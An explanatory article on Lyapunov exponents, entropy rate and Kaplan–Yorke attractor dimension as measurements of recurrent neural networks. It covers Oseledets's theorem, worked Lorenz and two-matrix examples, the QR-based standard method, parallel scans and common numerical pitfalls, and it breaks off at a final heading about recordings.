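# Lyapunov spectra and attractor dimension as measurements of recurrent neural networks

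## What are Lyapunov exponents, entropy rate and attractor dimension?

In a recurrent neural network, units feed back into one another, so the network's activity at each moment depends on its activity the moment before. Neuroscientists use these networks as models of cortical circuits, and engineers train them to process sequences. A recurrent network is a dynamical system because it maps a state and an input to the next state, so the tools mathematicians built to study planetary orbits and the weather also apply to it.

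Lyapunov exponents, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, measure how fast tiny disturbances to a system grow or die away. They can be used to estimate the entropy rate, which is how fast the system produces information, and the attractor dimension, which is how many dimensions the system's long-run activity fills.

### States, trajectories and attractors

Write the rule as

$$x(n+1) = G(x(n), u(n)),$$

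where $x(n)$ is a list of $N$ numbers, the condition of the network at step $n$, and $u(n)$ is the input at that step. The state space has one axis for each of the $N$ variables, so the whole condition of the network at a moment is a single point in it. With three variables the state space is like a room, and the network's activity is a dot moving around in the room. With a thousand variables nobody can picture it, but the algebra is the same. The path of the dot is a trajectory.

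If the input is absent or constant, the same rule applies at every step and the next state depends only on the current state. The classical theory covers this case. Some networks run in continuous time and follow $dx/dt = F(x)$. Simulating them with a small time step $\delta$ gives a step-by-step rule, $G(x) = x + \delta F(x)$.

An attractor is a set of states that trajectories settle into in the long run. The simplest is a fixed point, a state that the update rule maps to itself. A limit cycle repeats the same states after a finite period. Quasi-periodic motion winds around a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface or its higher-dimensional equivalent) without returning exactly to an earlier state. On a strange attractor, motion never repeats and depends sensitively on the starting point, and the attractor's geometry is usually fractal. A network can have several attractors, each with its own basin,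 the set of starting states that lead to it.

To follow a disturbance, take a state $x(n)$ and displace it by a tiny vector $v(n)$. The Jacobian $M(n)$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which variable $i$ of the next state changes as variable $j$ of the current state changes. For a small enough displacement,

$$v(n+1) = M(n)\,v(n).$$

The Jacobian depends on where the network is, so it changes along the trajectory.

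### From Jacobians to exponents

After $m$ steps the displacement is the starting displacement multiplied by the product $M(m)\cdots M(2)M(1)$. This product turns a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid. The singular values of the product, $\sigma_1(m) \ge \dots \ge \sigma_N(m)$, are the factors by which the ellipsoid's axes have stretched or shrunk. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, defines the exponents as the long-run exponential rates of those factors. If the $m$ steps take a time $t = m\delta$, then

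$$\lambda_i = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\log \sigma_i}{t}.$$

Dividing by $t$ makes each exponent a rate per unit of time. The Lyapunov spectrum is the full list of exponents, from largest to smallest. A displacement in a generic direction has some component along the fastest-growing axis, and that component soon dominates, so two nearby trajectories separate at the rate $\lambda_1$. The other exponents help determine how areas and volumes grow. A small area grows at the rate $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, a small three-dimensional volume at $\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3$, and so on.

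It is tempting to skip the product and look at the eigenvalues of each Jacobian instead. At a fixed point this works, because the Jacobian never changes. Elsewhere it can mislead badly. Take the matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A system that alternates between $A$ and $B$ multiplies some displacements by 4 every two steps, because $AB$ has an eigenvalue of 4. Its largest exponent is therefore $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per step, even though all the eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$ are zero, which on its own would suggest strong contraction. It is just as common for later steps to cancel growth, since a vector that grows during one stretch of the trajectory may point along a shrinking direction during the next.

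The displacement also has to be infinitesimal. Two trajectories on a bounded attractor can only get so far apart, so any finite separation eventually stops growing, and its average growth rate over infinite time is zero. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, therefore stress that the limit of zero displacement must be taken before the limit of infinite time. The exponent doesn't describe how trajectories behave once they have moved apart.

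### What Oseledets's theorem requires

The definition doesn't guarantee that the limit exists, but Valery Oseledets proved in 1968 that it does under conditions set out in *What are Lyapunov exponents, and why are they interesting?* (Wilkinson, 2016). The theorem requires an invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged, and the logarithm of the Jacobian's size must have a finite average under that measure. Then, for almost every starting state, the growth rate of every nonzero displacement converges to one of at most $N$ distinct values, whose multiplicities add up to $N$.

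For an invariant measure, the Lyapunov exponents may differ from one starting state to another. If the measure is also ergodic, meaning that one cannot split it into two parts that the dynamics keep separate, the exponents are the same for almost every starting state. It makes sense to talk about *the* spectrum of a system only in this case.

"Almost every" is defined relative to an invariant measure, and a chaotic system has many of these. For example, an unstable periodic orbit inside a strange attractor has its own invariant measure and its own exponents, although no simulation would stay on it. In a dissipative system, one that shrinks volumes in state space, the attractor has zero volume, so a starting state picked at random almost surely misses it. The measure needed is one that describes where typical trajectories spend their time. Clark assumes, as numerical studies do, that the network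 has exactly one such measure and that it is ergodic. This assumption fails if the network has several attractors, and each attractor then has its own spectrum.

### Reading the type of attractor from the signs

The signs of the exponents largely identify the type of attractor. The table follows the classification for continuous-time systems used in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (Kvalsund and Stovold, 2026).

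| Attractor | Exponents | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed point | all negative | 0 |
| Limit cycle | one zero, the rest negative | 1 |
| Quasi-periodic motion on a $k$-torus | $k$ zeros, the rest negative | $k$ |
| Strange attractor | at least one positive, at least one zero, the rest negative | usually fractional |

A cycle has a zero exponent because a state displaced forward along its own trajectory stays a fixed time ahead of the original, so the gap between them neither grows nor shrinks on average. For the same reason, any bounded continuous-time motion that does not end in a fixed point has a zero exponent.

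A positive Lyapunov exponent indicates chaos only when the motion stays bounded. The equation $dx/dt = x$ has an exponent of 1 but is not chaotic, because its nonzero solutions grow without bound.

In a network that updates in discrete steps, the forward shift is not available, and the zero can disappear. A stable cycle that repeats every $p$ steps is a stable fixed point of the $p$-step rule, so all its exponents are negative. Kvalsund and Stovold studied neural cellular automata trained to hold a picture of a gecko. In these systems, every cell in a grid repeatedly applies the same small trained network to its surroundings. All three trained versions kept moving on a tiny scale, although researchers had commonly assumed that such systems settle to fixed points. Only one had a leading exponent of zero. The other two had leading exponents of −0.005 and −0.009, so someone looking only at the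 signs would have mistaken them for fixed points.

Measuring a positive exponent also does not prove chaos. *Mathematical theory of Lyapunov exponents* (Young, 2013) illustrates this with the simple quadratic map $x \mapsto 1 - ax^2$. The map is chaotic for a set of parameters $a$ with positive total length, but arbitrarily close to each of those parameters are others for which almost every trajectory settles into a stable periodic cycle. A finite simulation in which no cycle has appeared cannot rule one out, however long it runs. For a neural network with hundreds of units, the sign of $\lambda_1$ is therefore numerical evidence, often very good evidence, about how the network behaves over the times simulated.

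### Entropy rate

Chaos is usually described as a loss of predictability. In information theory, it can also be seen as a source of information, because the longer we observe a chaotic system, the more we learn about its initial state.

If the state space is divided into cells and an observer sees only which cell the state occupies, two starting states in the same cell look identical. If the dynamics pull them apart, they later visit different cells, and the observer learns more about the starting state. The sequence of cells has entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible sequence. The entropy rate, formally the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, is the growth of this entropy per unit of time, for whichever division into cells makes that growth largest. If its value is $h$, the number of typical sequences of length $n$ grows roughly as $e^{hn}$.

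One example is the doubling map, which sends a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to the fractional part of $2x$. If the two cells are the lower and upper halves of the interval, each reading gives one more binary digit of the starting value, so the map produces one bit per step. The map also doubles every small gap, so its exponent is $\log 2$ nats, or one bit, per step.

That agreement is no accident, but it isn't universal either. David Ruelle proved the inequality

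$$h \le \sum_{\lambda_i>0} \lambda_i .$$

Stretching is the only source of new information, but some stretching may produce none, which Young calls "wasted expansion". An unstable fixed point is the extreme case. Its exponents in the unstable directions are positive, but a state exactly on it never moves, so the observer learns nothing and the entropy is zero.

Yakov Pesin showed that the inequality becomes an equality, known as Pesin's formula, if the invariant measure has a smooth density over state space. A dissipative network cannot satisfy this condition because its long-run activity occupies a set of zero volume. Ledrappier and Young (1985), in *The metric entropy of diffeomorphisms Part I*, gave a weaker condition. They showed that when the largest exponent is positive, the formula holds exactly for SRB measures, named after Yakov Sinai, Ruelle and Rufus Bowen. An SRB measure is smooth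 along the expanding directions but need not be smooth along the contracting ones. Young describes these measures in *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?* as "the invariant measures most compatible with volume when volume is not preserved".

Some attractors have no SRB measure, and proving that a particular system has one is about as hard as proving that it is chaotic. In practice, people who study networks don't try to prove it. Engelken and colleagues compute the sum of the positive exponents and call it the "entropy rate", as does Clark. This sum is always an upper bound on the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, and it equals that entropy if the SRB condition holds.

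### Attractor dimension

The Lyapunov spectrum provides a way to estimate the dimension of a network's attractor. The dimension can also be measured by covering the attractor with small boxes and seeing how the number of boxes grows as they shrink, but this is impractical for a network because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

In a chaotic dissipative system small lengths grow, because $\lambda_1$ is positive, while full $N$-dimensional volumes shrink. Somewhere in between, growth and contraction balance. Let $k$ be the largest number for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k$ is not negative. Volumes of dimension $k$ do not shrink and volumes of dimension $k+1$ do, so the balance lies between the two. Linear interpolation gives the Kaplan–Yorke dimension,

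$$D = k + \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{|\lambda_{k+1}|}.$$

A counting argument leads to the same formula and explains the fraction. Suppose we cover the attractor with small cubes and let the dynamics act for a time $t$. Each cube becomes a sliver, long in some directions and thin in others. We then cover the slivers with new cubes whose sides are smaller by the factor $e^{\lambda_{k+1}t}$. Covering a sliver takes $e^{(\lambda_i-\lambda_{k+1})t}$ new cubes in each of the first $k$ directions, and one is enough in the remaining directions. The exponential rate at which the number of cubes grows, divided by the exponential rate at which their sides shrink, is $\sum_{i\le k}(\lambda_i-\lambda_{k+1})/|\lambda_{k+1}|$, which simplifies to $D$.

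The formula gives the correct dimension for a limit cycle, which is 1, and for a $k$-torus, which is $k$. For strange attractors, James Kaplan and James Yorke conjectured that $D$ equals the information dimension. This is the exponent $d$ for which the share of the invariant measure inside a small ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a typical point scales as $\varepsilon^{d}$. According to MathWorld's *Kaplan-Yorke Conjecture*, their original 1979 version concerned two-dimensional maps and the box-counting dimension, and it was proved in 1982. The general version, which uses the information dimension, has been proved only in special cases.

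The Kaplan–Yorke formula also has known exceptions. *Coupled skinny baker's maps and the Kaplan–Yorke conjecture* (2013) starts from one, a system of two uncoupled parts. As a made-up example, suppose one two-dimensional map has exponents 1 and −2, which give it a dimension of 1.5, and another has exponents 1 and −4, which give it 1.25. If the two run side by side without any connection, the true dimension of the pair is the sum, 2.75. The pooled spectrum is 1, 1, −2, −4, and its first three exponents add up to zero, so the formula gives 3. The formula overestimates the dimension because it balances the expansion of both maps against the contraction of the first, although the second map cannot spread states along the first map's axes.

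The conjecture is therefore about "typical" systems. A densely connected network does not split into independent parts like this, but nobody has proved the equality for recurrent networks in general. For a network, "attractor dimension" means the Kaplan–Yorke number, even though its exact relation to the fractal geometry is not settled.

### A worked example: the Lorenz system

Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection has three variables:

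$$\dot x = \sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot y = x(r-z)-y,\qquad \dot z = xy-bz .$$

With the standard parameters $\sigma=10$, $r=28$ and $b=8/3$, the Lorenz system's exponents are 0.906, 0 and −14.573 per unit of time. *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* (Sprott, 2005) gives the nonzero exponents as 0.90563 and −14.57219.

These values can be checked exactly, because the exponents must sum to the average rate at which volume grows. For the Lorenz equations, this rate is the same everywhere and equals the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries, $-\sigma-1-b=-13.667$. The exponents give the same total, $0.906+0-14.573=-13.667$. At this rate, a small blob of starting states shrinks to about a millionth of its volume in one unit of time.

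The running sums are 0.906, 0.906 and −13.667, so $k=2$ and

$$D = 2 + \frac{0.906+0}{14.573} \approx 2.06 .$$

The attractor has a dimension slightly above 2, the dimension of a surface, because contraction is so much stronger than expansion that the layers of the fractal lie almost flat against each other.

There is one positive exponent, so the entropy rate is 0.906 nats per unit of time, or 1.31 bits after dividing by $\log 2$. At this rate, a small error grows tenfold in about 2.5 units of time, so each extra decimal digit of precision in the starting state extends a forecast by only about 2.5 units.

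Numerical estimates can be inaccurate even in three dimensions. Kvalsund and Stovold tested their method on the Lorenz system and obtained exponents of 1.005, 0.003 and −14.953. The largest exponent, and therefore the entropy rate, is about 11 percent too high. The error has little effect on the dimension, which is 2.07 when calculated from their estimates.

### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

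The Lyapunov spectrum of a network is the same whether we record each unit's input current, its firing rate, or the units mixed together by an invertible matrix.

Suppose $y=\psi(x)$ is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse (a diffeomorphism). In the new coordinates, the long product of Jacobians $T$ becomes $\psi'(x_{\text{end}})\,T\,\psi'(x_{\text{start}})^{-1}$, where $\psi'$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\psi$. The change of coordinates adds only one factor at each end, however long the trajectory is. On a bounded attractor these factors stay within fixed limits, so their contribution to the logarithm divided by the elapsed time goes to zero as the trajectory gets longer. The exponents therefore do not change, and neither do the entropy rate and the attractor dimension. Dimension measures based on the variance of the activity, such as the participation ratio, can change.

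These quantities are guaranteed to stay the same only under invertible changes of coordinates, which excludes recording 50 units out of 1,000 or projecting the activity onto its leading principal components. Changing the unit of time from seconds to milliseconds divides every exponent and the entropy rate by 1,000, but leaves the dimension unchanged because it depends only on ratios of exponents. Since the spectrum does not depend on the choice of coordinates, it cannot be used to identify which units carry which part of the activity.

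### The standard random network

Most of what researchers know about the spectra of recurrent networks comes from a single model, which Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers introduced in 1988. It has $N$ units. Unit $i$ receives a total input current $h_i$ and sends out the firing rate $\tanh(h_i)$, which levels off at −1 and 1:

$$\tau\,\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\tanh(h_j), \qquad J_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{g^2}{N}\right).$$

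The term $-h_i$ is a leak that makes each unit's current decay to zero with time constant $\tau$ when the unit receives no input. The weights $J_{ij}$ are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, and they stay fixed while the network runs. Dividing the variance by $N$ keeps the total input to a unit at about the same size as the network grows, which leaves the coupling strength $g$ as the one parameter that matters. In the limit of large $N$, activity decays to the fixed point $h=0$ when $g$ is below 1 and is chaotic when $g$ is above 1.

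For this model the matrix that governs small disturbances is short enough to write down. In the notation of Engelken and colleagues its entries are

$$D_{ij} = -\delta_{ij} + J_{ij}\,\mathrm{sech}^2(h_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and a disturbance $v$ obeys $\tau\,dv/dt = Dv$. The factor $\mathrm{sech}^2(h_j)$ is the slope of the tanh curve at the current state of unit $j$. When the unit is near zero the slope is close to 1 and a disturbance passes through to the other units at full strength. When the unit has saturated, the slope is close to 0 and the disturbance goes nowhere.

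Engelken and colleagues set the self-connections $J_{ii}$ to zero, so the diagonal entries of $D$ sum to exactly $-N$. The exponents therefore sum to $-N/\tau$ at any coupling strength, just as the Lorenz exponents must sum to −13.667. The network's state-space volume shrinks at the same rate however chaotic the network becomes.

Clark works with the version in discrete time. With $h(n)$ for the list of all $N$ currents at step $n$, $J$ for the matrix of weights, and a tanh that acts on each current separately, it reads

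$$h(n+1) = \delta\, J \tanh(h(n)) + (1-\delta)\, h(n).$$

The time step $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Small values approximate the continuous equation. At $\delta=1$ the leak term vanishes and each step is a matrix multiplication and a tanh, as in the plain recurrent networks used in machine learning.

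## How are these numbers computed for a network, and how can the computation go wrong?

Computing the exponents directly from their definition soon gives wrong answers on a computer. The direct method multiplies the Jacobians along a long trajectory, takes the logarithms of the product's singular values, and divides by the elapsed time.

### Why the direct product fails

Part of the trouble is that a product that keeps growing or shrinking exponentially eventually leaves the range that floating-point numbers can represent. That range covers magnitudes from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$ in 32-bit format and from about $10^{-308}$ to $10^{308}$ in 64-bit format. In *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation*, Heinsen and Kozachkov (2025) tried to multiply chains of random Gaussian matrices with 8 to 1,024 rows for a million steps, but every chain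 failed early in both formats.

Rescaling the product from time to time would fix this, but another problem often sets in much sooner. The fastest-growing direction comes to dominate, so all the columns of the product end up pointing nearly the same way. The small differences between them hold the information about the other exponents, and rounding erases those differences.

The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, measures how far this has gone. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, tracked it in networks of 80 units, using 256 bits per number so that rounding would not distort the measurement. The condition number for the first $m$ directions grew with time $t$ roughly as $e^{(\lambda_1-\lambda_m)t}$. As a rule of thumb, a calculation with a condition number of $10^p$ loses at least $p$ digits of precision, and an ordinary 64-bit number has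 about 16. In the Lorenz system $\lambda_1-\lambda_3$ is about 15.5 per unit of time, so the direct product loses the smallest exponent after about 2.4 units of time, although the numbers would not overflow for hundreds of units.

### The standard method

Giancarlo Benettin, Luigi Galgani, Antonio Giorgilli and Jean-Marie Strelcyn published the standard method in 1980. It carries $k$ perpendicular unit vectors along the trajectory and multiplies them by the Jacobian at each step, which stretches and tilts them. Every few steps, it records the stretching and makes the vectors perpendicular again, before they become nearly parallel. This avoids forming the long product of Jacobians.

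The usual tool for the last two jobs is the QR decomposition, which writes an $N\times k$ matrix as a product $QR$. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $R$ is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal) with positive diagonal entries. For two columns, $R_{11}$ is the length of the first and $R_{22}$ is the height of the second above the line through the first, so $R_{11}R_{22}$ is the area of the parallelogram they span. In general, the product of the first $m$ diagonal entries is the $m$-dimensional volume that the first $m$ columns span.

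Volumes of dimension $m$ grow at the rate $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m$. The average of $\log R_{11}$ per unit of time is therefore $\lambda_1$, and the average of $\log R_{11}+\log R_{22}$ is $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$. Subtracting the first average from the second shows that the average of $\log R_{22}$ is $\lambda_2$. In the same way, each later exponent $\lambda_i$ is the average of $\log R_{ii}$.

Replacing the tilted vectors loses nothing that matters. The new first vector points the same way as the old one, the new first two span the same plane as the old two, and so on. In exact arithmetic, with a decomposition after every step,

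$$M(m)\cdots M(1)\,Q_0 = Q_m\,R_m\cdots R_1 .$$

The diagonal of a product of upper triangular matrices is the product of their diagonals, so the computer only has to add up logarithms.

In pseudocode, with $G$ for the update rule, $\delta$ for the time step and a decomposition every $w$ steps:

```
choose a starting state h
choose a random N × k matrix Q with orthonormal columns
run the loop below for a warm-up period, then set every S_i to 0

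for n = 1, 2, ..., n_total:
    M ← Jacobian of G at h
    Q ← M Q
    h ← G(h)
    if n is a multiple of w:
        Q, R ← QR decomposition of Q
        S_i ← S_i + log R_ii        for i = 1, ..., k

λ_i ← S_i / (n_total · δ)           for i = 1, ..., k
```

### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose the Jacobian along a trajectory alternates between

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&4\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

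Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. Anyone who read the exponents off the eigenvalues would report $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$ twice, and a dimension of 0. Starting from the two coordinate directions and decomposing after every step, the standard method gives:

| Step | Jacobian | $\log R_{11}$ | $\log R_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2 | $A^{\mathsf T}$ | 1.394 | −2.780 |
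| 3 | $A$ | 1.402 | −2.788 |
| 4 | $A^{\mathsf T}$ | 1.402 | −2.788 |

From the third step on, the entries stay the same to three decimals. The exponents are about 1.40 and −2.79 per step, and the Kaplan–Yorke formula gives $1+1.402/2.788\approx1.50$. (Two fixed matrices have no attractor of their own, so they stand in here for the Jacobians of a bounded nonlinear network.)

The result is easy to check. The product $AA^{\mathsf T}$ covers two steps, so the exponents are half the logarithms of its eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues are about 16.50 and 0.0038, which gives 1.40 and −2.79. The exponents sum to the logarithm of the determinant, $\log 0.25\approx-1.39$, as they must.

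The displacement grows because $A$ and $A^{\mathsf T}$ alternate. $A$ turns a displacement of the second variable into one about four times as large, mostly in the first, and $A^{\mathsf T}$ turns that into one about four times as large again, mostly in the second. If $A$ acted at every step, the displacement would grow briefly and then shrink at the rate set by $A$'s eigenvalue.

The real parts of the Jacobian's eigenvalues on the attractor can come fairly close to the Lyapunov exponents. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) reports this for large random networks of threshold-linear units, whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in proportion to the input above it. The paper explains the match with a heuristic argument rather than a proof, so anyone using this shortcut in another kind of network would first have to check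 it against exponents from the standard method.

### How many exponents are enough

Computing the entropy rate requires only the positive exponents. Computing the attractor dimension requires a few more, up to the first one that makes the running sum negative. For most of the 4,096-unit networks where Clark needed only these two quantities, the largest 256 to 1,024 exponents were enough. If the sum of all $k$ computed exponents is still positive, the result shows only that the dimension is at least $k$.

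Computing only the top $k$ exponents takes much less computation than computing the full spectrum. Multiplying a dense Jacobian by $k$ vectors takes about $N^2k$ multiplications per step, and the number of operations in a QR decomposition grows as $Nk^2$. For the full spectrum, $k=N$, so both grow as $N^3$. With $N=4096$, computing only the top 512 exponents reduces the operations by a factor of 8 for the matrix multiplication and 64 for the decomposition.

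Whether the Jacobian multiplication or the orthonormalisation takes longer depends on the wiring and the hardware. In a lattice where each site affects only its neighbours, most entries of the Jacobian are zero, so the multiplication takes little computation. The 1995 study *Lyapunov spectral analysis of a nonequilibrium Ising-like transition* used such lattices, and the orthonormalisations took up most of the time on a parallel supercomputer. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, also found orthonormalisation to be the most computationally demanding step, though their whole calculation took only about 4 percent as long as training the network.

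The Jacobian of a very large system may not fit in memory. Kvalsund and Stovold studied neural cellular automata that have 25,600 variables, excluding padding, so a full Jacobian would have 655 million entries. They instead ran slightly displaced copies of the system alongside the original, measured how far the copies had drifted after each step, and rescaled and re-orthonormalised the differences. This gave them the ten largest exponents for two of the three automata and the fifty largest for the third. The accuracy of this method depends on the size of the displacement, which they set to $10^{-4}$. If it is too large, the copies no longer respond linearly, and if it is too small, most of the measured difference is rounding error. Automatic differentiation avoids this problem by computing the product of a Jacobian and a vector directly, but Kvalsund and Stovold found it slower and not noticeably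 more accurate.

### Spreading the work over time steps

The loop in the pseudocode is sequential because each step needs the vectors from the previous step. Graphics processors get their speed from doing many calculations at once, so a long run on a small system leaves them mostly idle.

Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so the Jacobians can be multiplied in parallel. Eight Jacobians can be combined into four pairs, then two groups of four, then one product, which takes three rounds instead of seven sequential steps. A parallel scan does this for $T$ Jacobians in a number of rounds proportional to $\log T$ and also returns all the intermediate products. The standard method cannot use a scan directly, because the normalisation at each step depends on the vectors at that step, and leaving it out brings back overflow and collapse.

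Heinsen and Kozachkov store logarithms to avoid overflow. Their "generalized order of magnitude" is a complex number whose exponential is real. Its real part is the logarithm of the magnitude, and its imaginary part is 0 for a positive number and $\pi$ for a negative one, so −20 becomes about $3.00+3.14i$. Numbers are multiplied by adding their logarithms, and 64 bits are enough for magnitudes up to about $e^{10^{38}}$. The chains of random matrices that had failed earlier ran for the full million steps in this format.

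A separate method, called selective resetting, prevents collapse. During the scan, the algorithm checks whether any two vectors have become nearly parallel, and if so it replaces the set with perpendicular vectors spanning the same subspace. The scan leaves a usable set of vectors at every time step. The algorithm then orthonormalises all the sets at once, applies each Jacobian to its own set, runs a second round of QR decompositions and averages the logarithms as usual. With enough processors, the time grows as $\log T$. On a collection of dynamical systems from astrophysics, climatology, biochemistry and other fields, this gave accurate spectra orders of magnitude faster than the sequential method on one GPU. The gain levelled off at around 100,000 steps, where the simultaneous decompositions used up the GPU's capacity.

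This approach would need a lot of memory for large networks, because the scan multiplies whole Jacobians together even when only the leading exponents matter. For 4,096 units, each Jacobian takes up 134 megabytes in 64-bit format, so 10,000 steps would need 1.3 terabytes.

The scan also requires the Jacobians, which depend on the trajectory. Methods such as DEER compute the trajectory in parallel by guessing all of it at once and correcting the guess repeatedly until every state follows from the one before. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, proved that the total time grows at worst as $(\log T)^2$ when the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, but that the problem becomes exponentially harder with the length of the trajectory when the exponent is positive. With a positive exponent, a guess with a tiny error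 in its first state can satisfy every later step perfectly and still end up far from the true trajectory, so the mismatches between successive states give almost no information for correcting it. Experiments in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) show that the number of corrections rises sharply just where a family of recurrent networks stops being predictable.

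Chaotic networks, the ones with an interesting dimension and entropy rate, therefore still have to be run step by step. This hardly matters in a large network, because advancing the state takes about $N^2$ multiplications per step and advancing the $k$ vectors takes $k$ times as many.

### Testing against known answers

The best way to find mistakes is to run the code on a system with a known spectrum. In Kvalsund and Stovold's test on the Lorenz system, the largest exponent was 11 percent too high, but the dimension was nearly correct. The fractional part of that dimension is the largest exponent divided by the absolute value of the smallest. This ratio is only about 0.06, so even a sizeable relative error in it barely changes the dimension.

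In a large network, by contrast, small errors in the exponents can add up. If each of the first $k$ exponents is too high by $\varepsilon$, their sum is too high by $k\varepsilon$ and the dimension rises by about $k\varepsilon/|\lambda_{k+1}|$. With made-up but reasonable values of $k=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $|\lambda_{k+1}|=0.5$, the dimension is too high by about 2.

The Lorenz estimates also have the wrong sum, −13.945 instead of the −13.667 that the equations require. The middle exponent, which should be zero, was estimated at 0.003, so checking it alone would have missed the error. The sum can also be checked for the standard random network, where it must equal $-N/\tau$, but only if one computes all the exponents.

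Engelken and colleagues also checked the largest exponent against the growth of a small displacement in a direct simulation and against mean-field theory, which predicts its value for infinitely large networks. They confirmed that the exponent along the trajectory approaches zero as the time step shrinks, that a different random starting set of vectors gives the same spectrum, and that extra floating-point precision does not systematically change the spectrum.

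### Runs that are too short or begin too early

The exponents are averages over infinite time. In a finite run, the random error typically falls only as one over the square root of the run's length, so each additional correct digit requires a run a hundred times as long. The length needed varies a great deal. The 1995 lattice study needed about 50,000 steps to get the dimension and entropy rate to within one percent. Clark averaged over 2,000 to 8,000 units of time. *Harnessing omnipresent oscillator networks as computational resource* (2025) reports that the three largest exponents of a trained oscillator network needed runs 5 to 12 times as long as the training data to converge, and that a scan over the network's parameters took about a week on one processor.

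Engelken and colleagues checked whether selected exponents had settled by plotting them against the length of the run, for ten networks at each setting. Vogt and colleagues averaged over ten input sequences of only 100 steps each, and called the use of finite sequences for an infinite-time quantity "perhaps the most glaring adaptation" in their method. Averaging over many short runs reduces random error but leaves any bias that all the runs share. *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I* (Wang, 2026) develops a theory of the spectrum for large random networks, both at finite times and in the infinite-time limit, which researchers can compare with the results of a short run.

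One shared bias comes from skipping the warm-up, during which the state reaches the attractor and the vectors align with the right directions. In the two-matrix example, the vectors need only two steps to align, but a ten-step average that includes those steps gives a largest exponent of 1.19 instead of 1.40. In a network with many closely spaced exponents, the individual vectors can take much longer to align.

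It can also be hard to tell when the state has settled. Kvalsund and Stovold's automaton showed the correct gecko after 60 steps, but its state kept drifting until around step 1,000. They discarded the first 2,000 to 4,000 steps of their runs.

### Vectors that collapse and time steps that are too long

Doing fewer QR decompositions saves time, but too long an interval between them distorts the low end of the spectrum. Over an interval $T$, the lengths of the first and last vectors come to differ by a factor of roughly $e^{(\lambda_1-\lambda_k)T}$. Sixteen digits of precision correspond to a factor of about $e^{37}$, so an estimated exponent cannot be much lower than $\lambda_1-37/T$. Exponents that are really lower are all estimated near this limit, and the resulting false plateau is easy to mistake for a real group of directions that decay at the same rate.

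Engelken and colleagues saw the flattening when they tried intervals from $0.1\tau$ to $100\tau$ in networks of 1,000 units. With an interval of $\tau$, the errors in the entropy rate and dimension were orders of magnitude smaller than the differences between random networks. They recommend estimating a rough spectrum from a short first run, then setting the interval in inverse proportion to the difference between its largest and smallest exponents. The leading exponents are much less sensitive to the interval. When Vogt and colleagues lengthened it, the second half of the spectrum changed but the first half stayed nearly the same.

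For networks in continuous time, the simulation's time step is another source of error. With a time step of $\delta$, the simplest scheme, Euler's method, multiplies a quantity that decays at rate 1 by $1-\delta$ in each step. The computed exponent is therefore $\log(1-\delta)/\delta$ instead of −1, which gives −1.005 for a time step of 0.01 and −1.054 for a time step of 0.1. Strongly coupled networks need smaller steps because their Jacobian changes much faster than their activity. Clark used a more accurate fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme with a step of 0.1, halved the step for $g\ge 6$, and moved the vectors with the exact Jacobian of that scheme. A network that actually updates in coarse steps is a different system with a different spectrum, so its step is part of the model rather than a source of error.

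### Which network, and which variables

Even a perfect calculation describes only one set of weights. Engelken and colleagues found that the spectrum did not depend on the starting state but did vary from one random network to the next. Averaging out this variation requires larger networks or more of them, not a longer run. The variation is greatest near the onset of chaos. In theory, chaos begins at a coupling strength of 1, but the median onset across 100 networks of 50 units was about 4, and many small networks never became chaotic. With 10,000 units, the median onset was about 1.1. Clark therefore took the median over five networks of 8,192 or 16,384 units close to the onset.

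In networks with memory cells, the number of exponents depends on what counts as the state. Each unit in a long short-term memory network (LSTM) has an output and a cell, a stored value that gates can keep, overwrite or release. Engelken notes that the Jacobian for $N$ such units has $2N$ rows and columns, which gives $2N$ exponents. Vogt and colleagues used only the outputs and so computed $N$ exponents, but acknowledged that further variables could add another $N$.

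Leaving out the cells can hide the slowly decaying directions that an LSTM is designed to provide. For example, a unit with no recurrent weights might keep 99 percent of its cell's value at each step. A disturbance to the cell then decays at a rate of $\log 0.99\approx-0.01$ per step, so it lasts for about 100 steps. But the output at one step has no direct effect on the output at the next, because the memory passes through the cell. The Jacobian of the outputs alone is therefore zero, which wrongly implies that every disturbance vanishes immediately.

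### When there is only a recording

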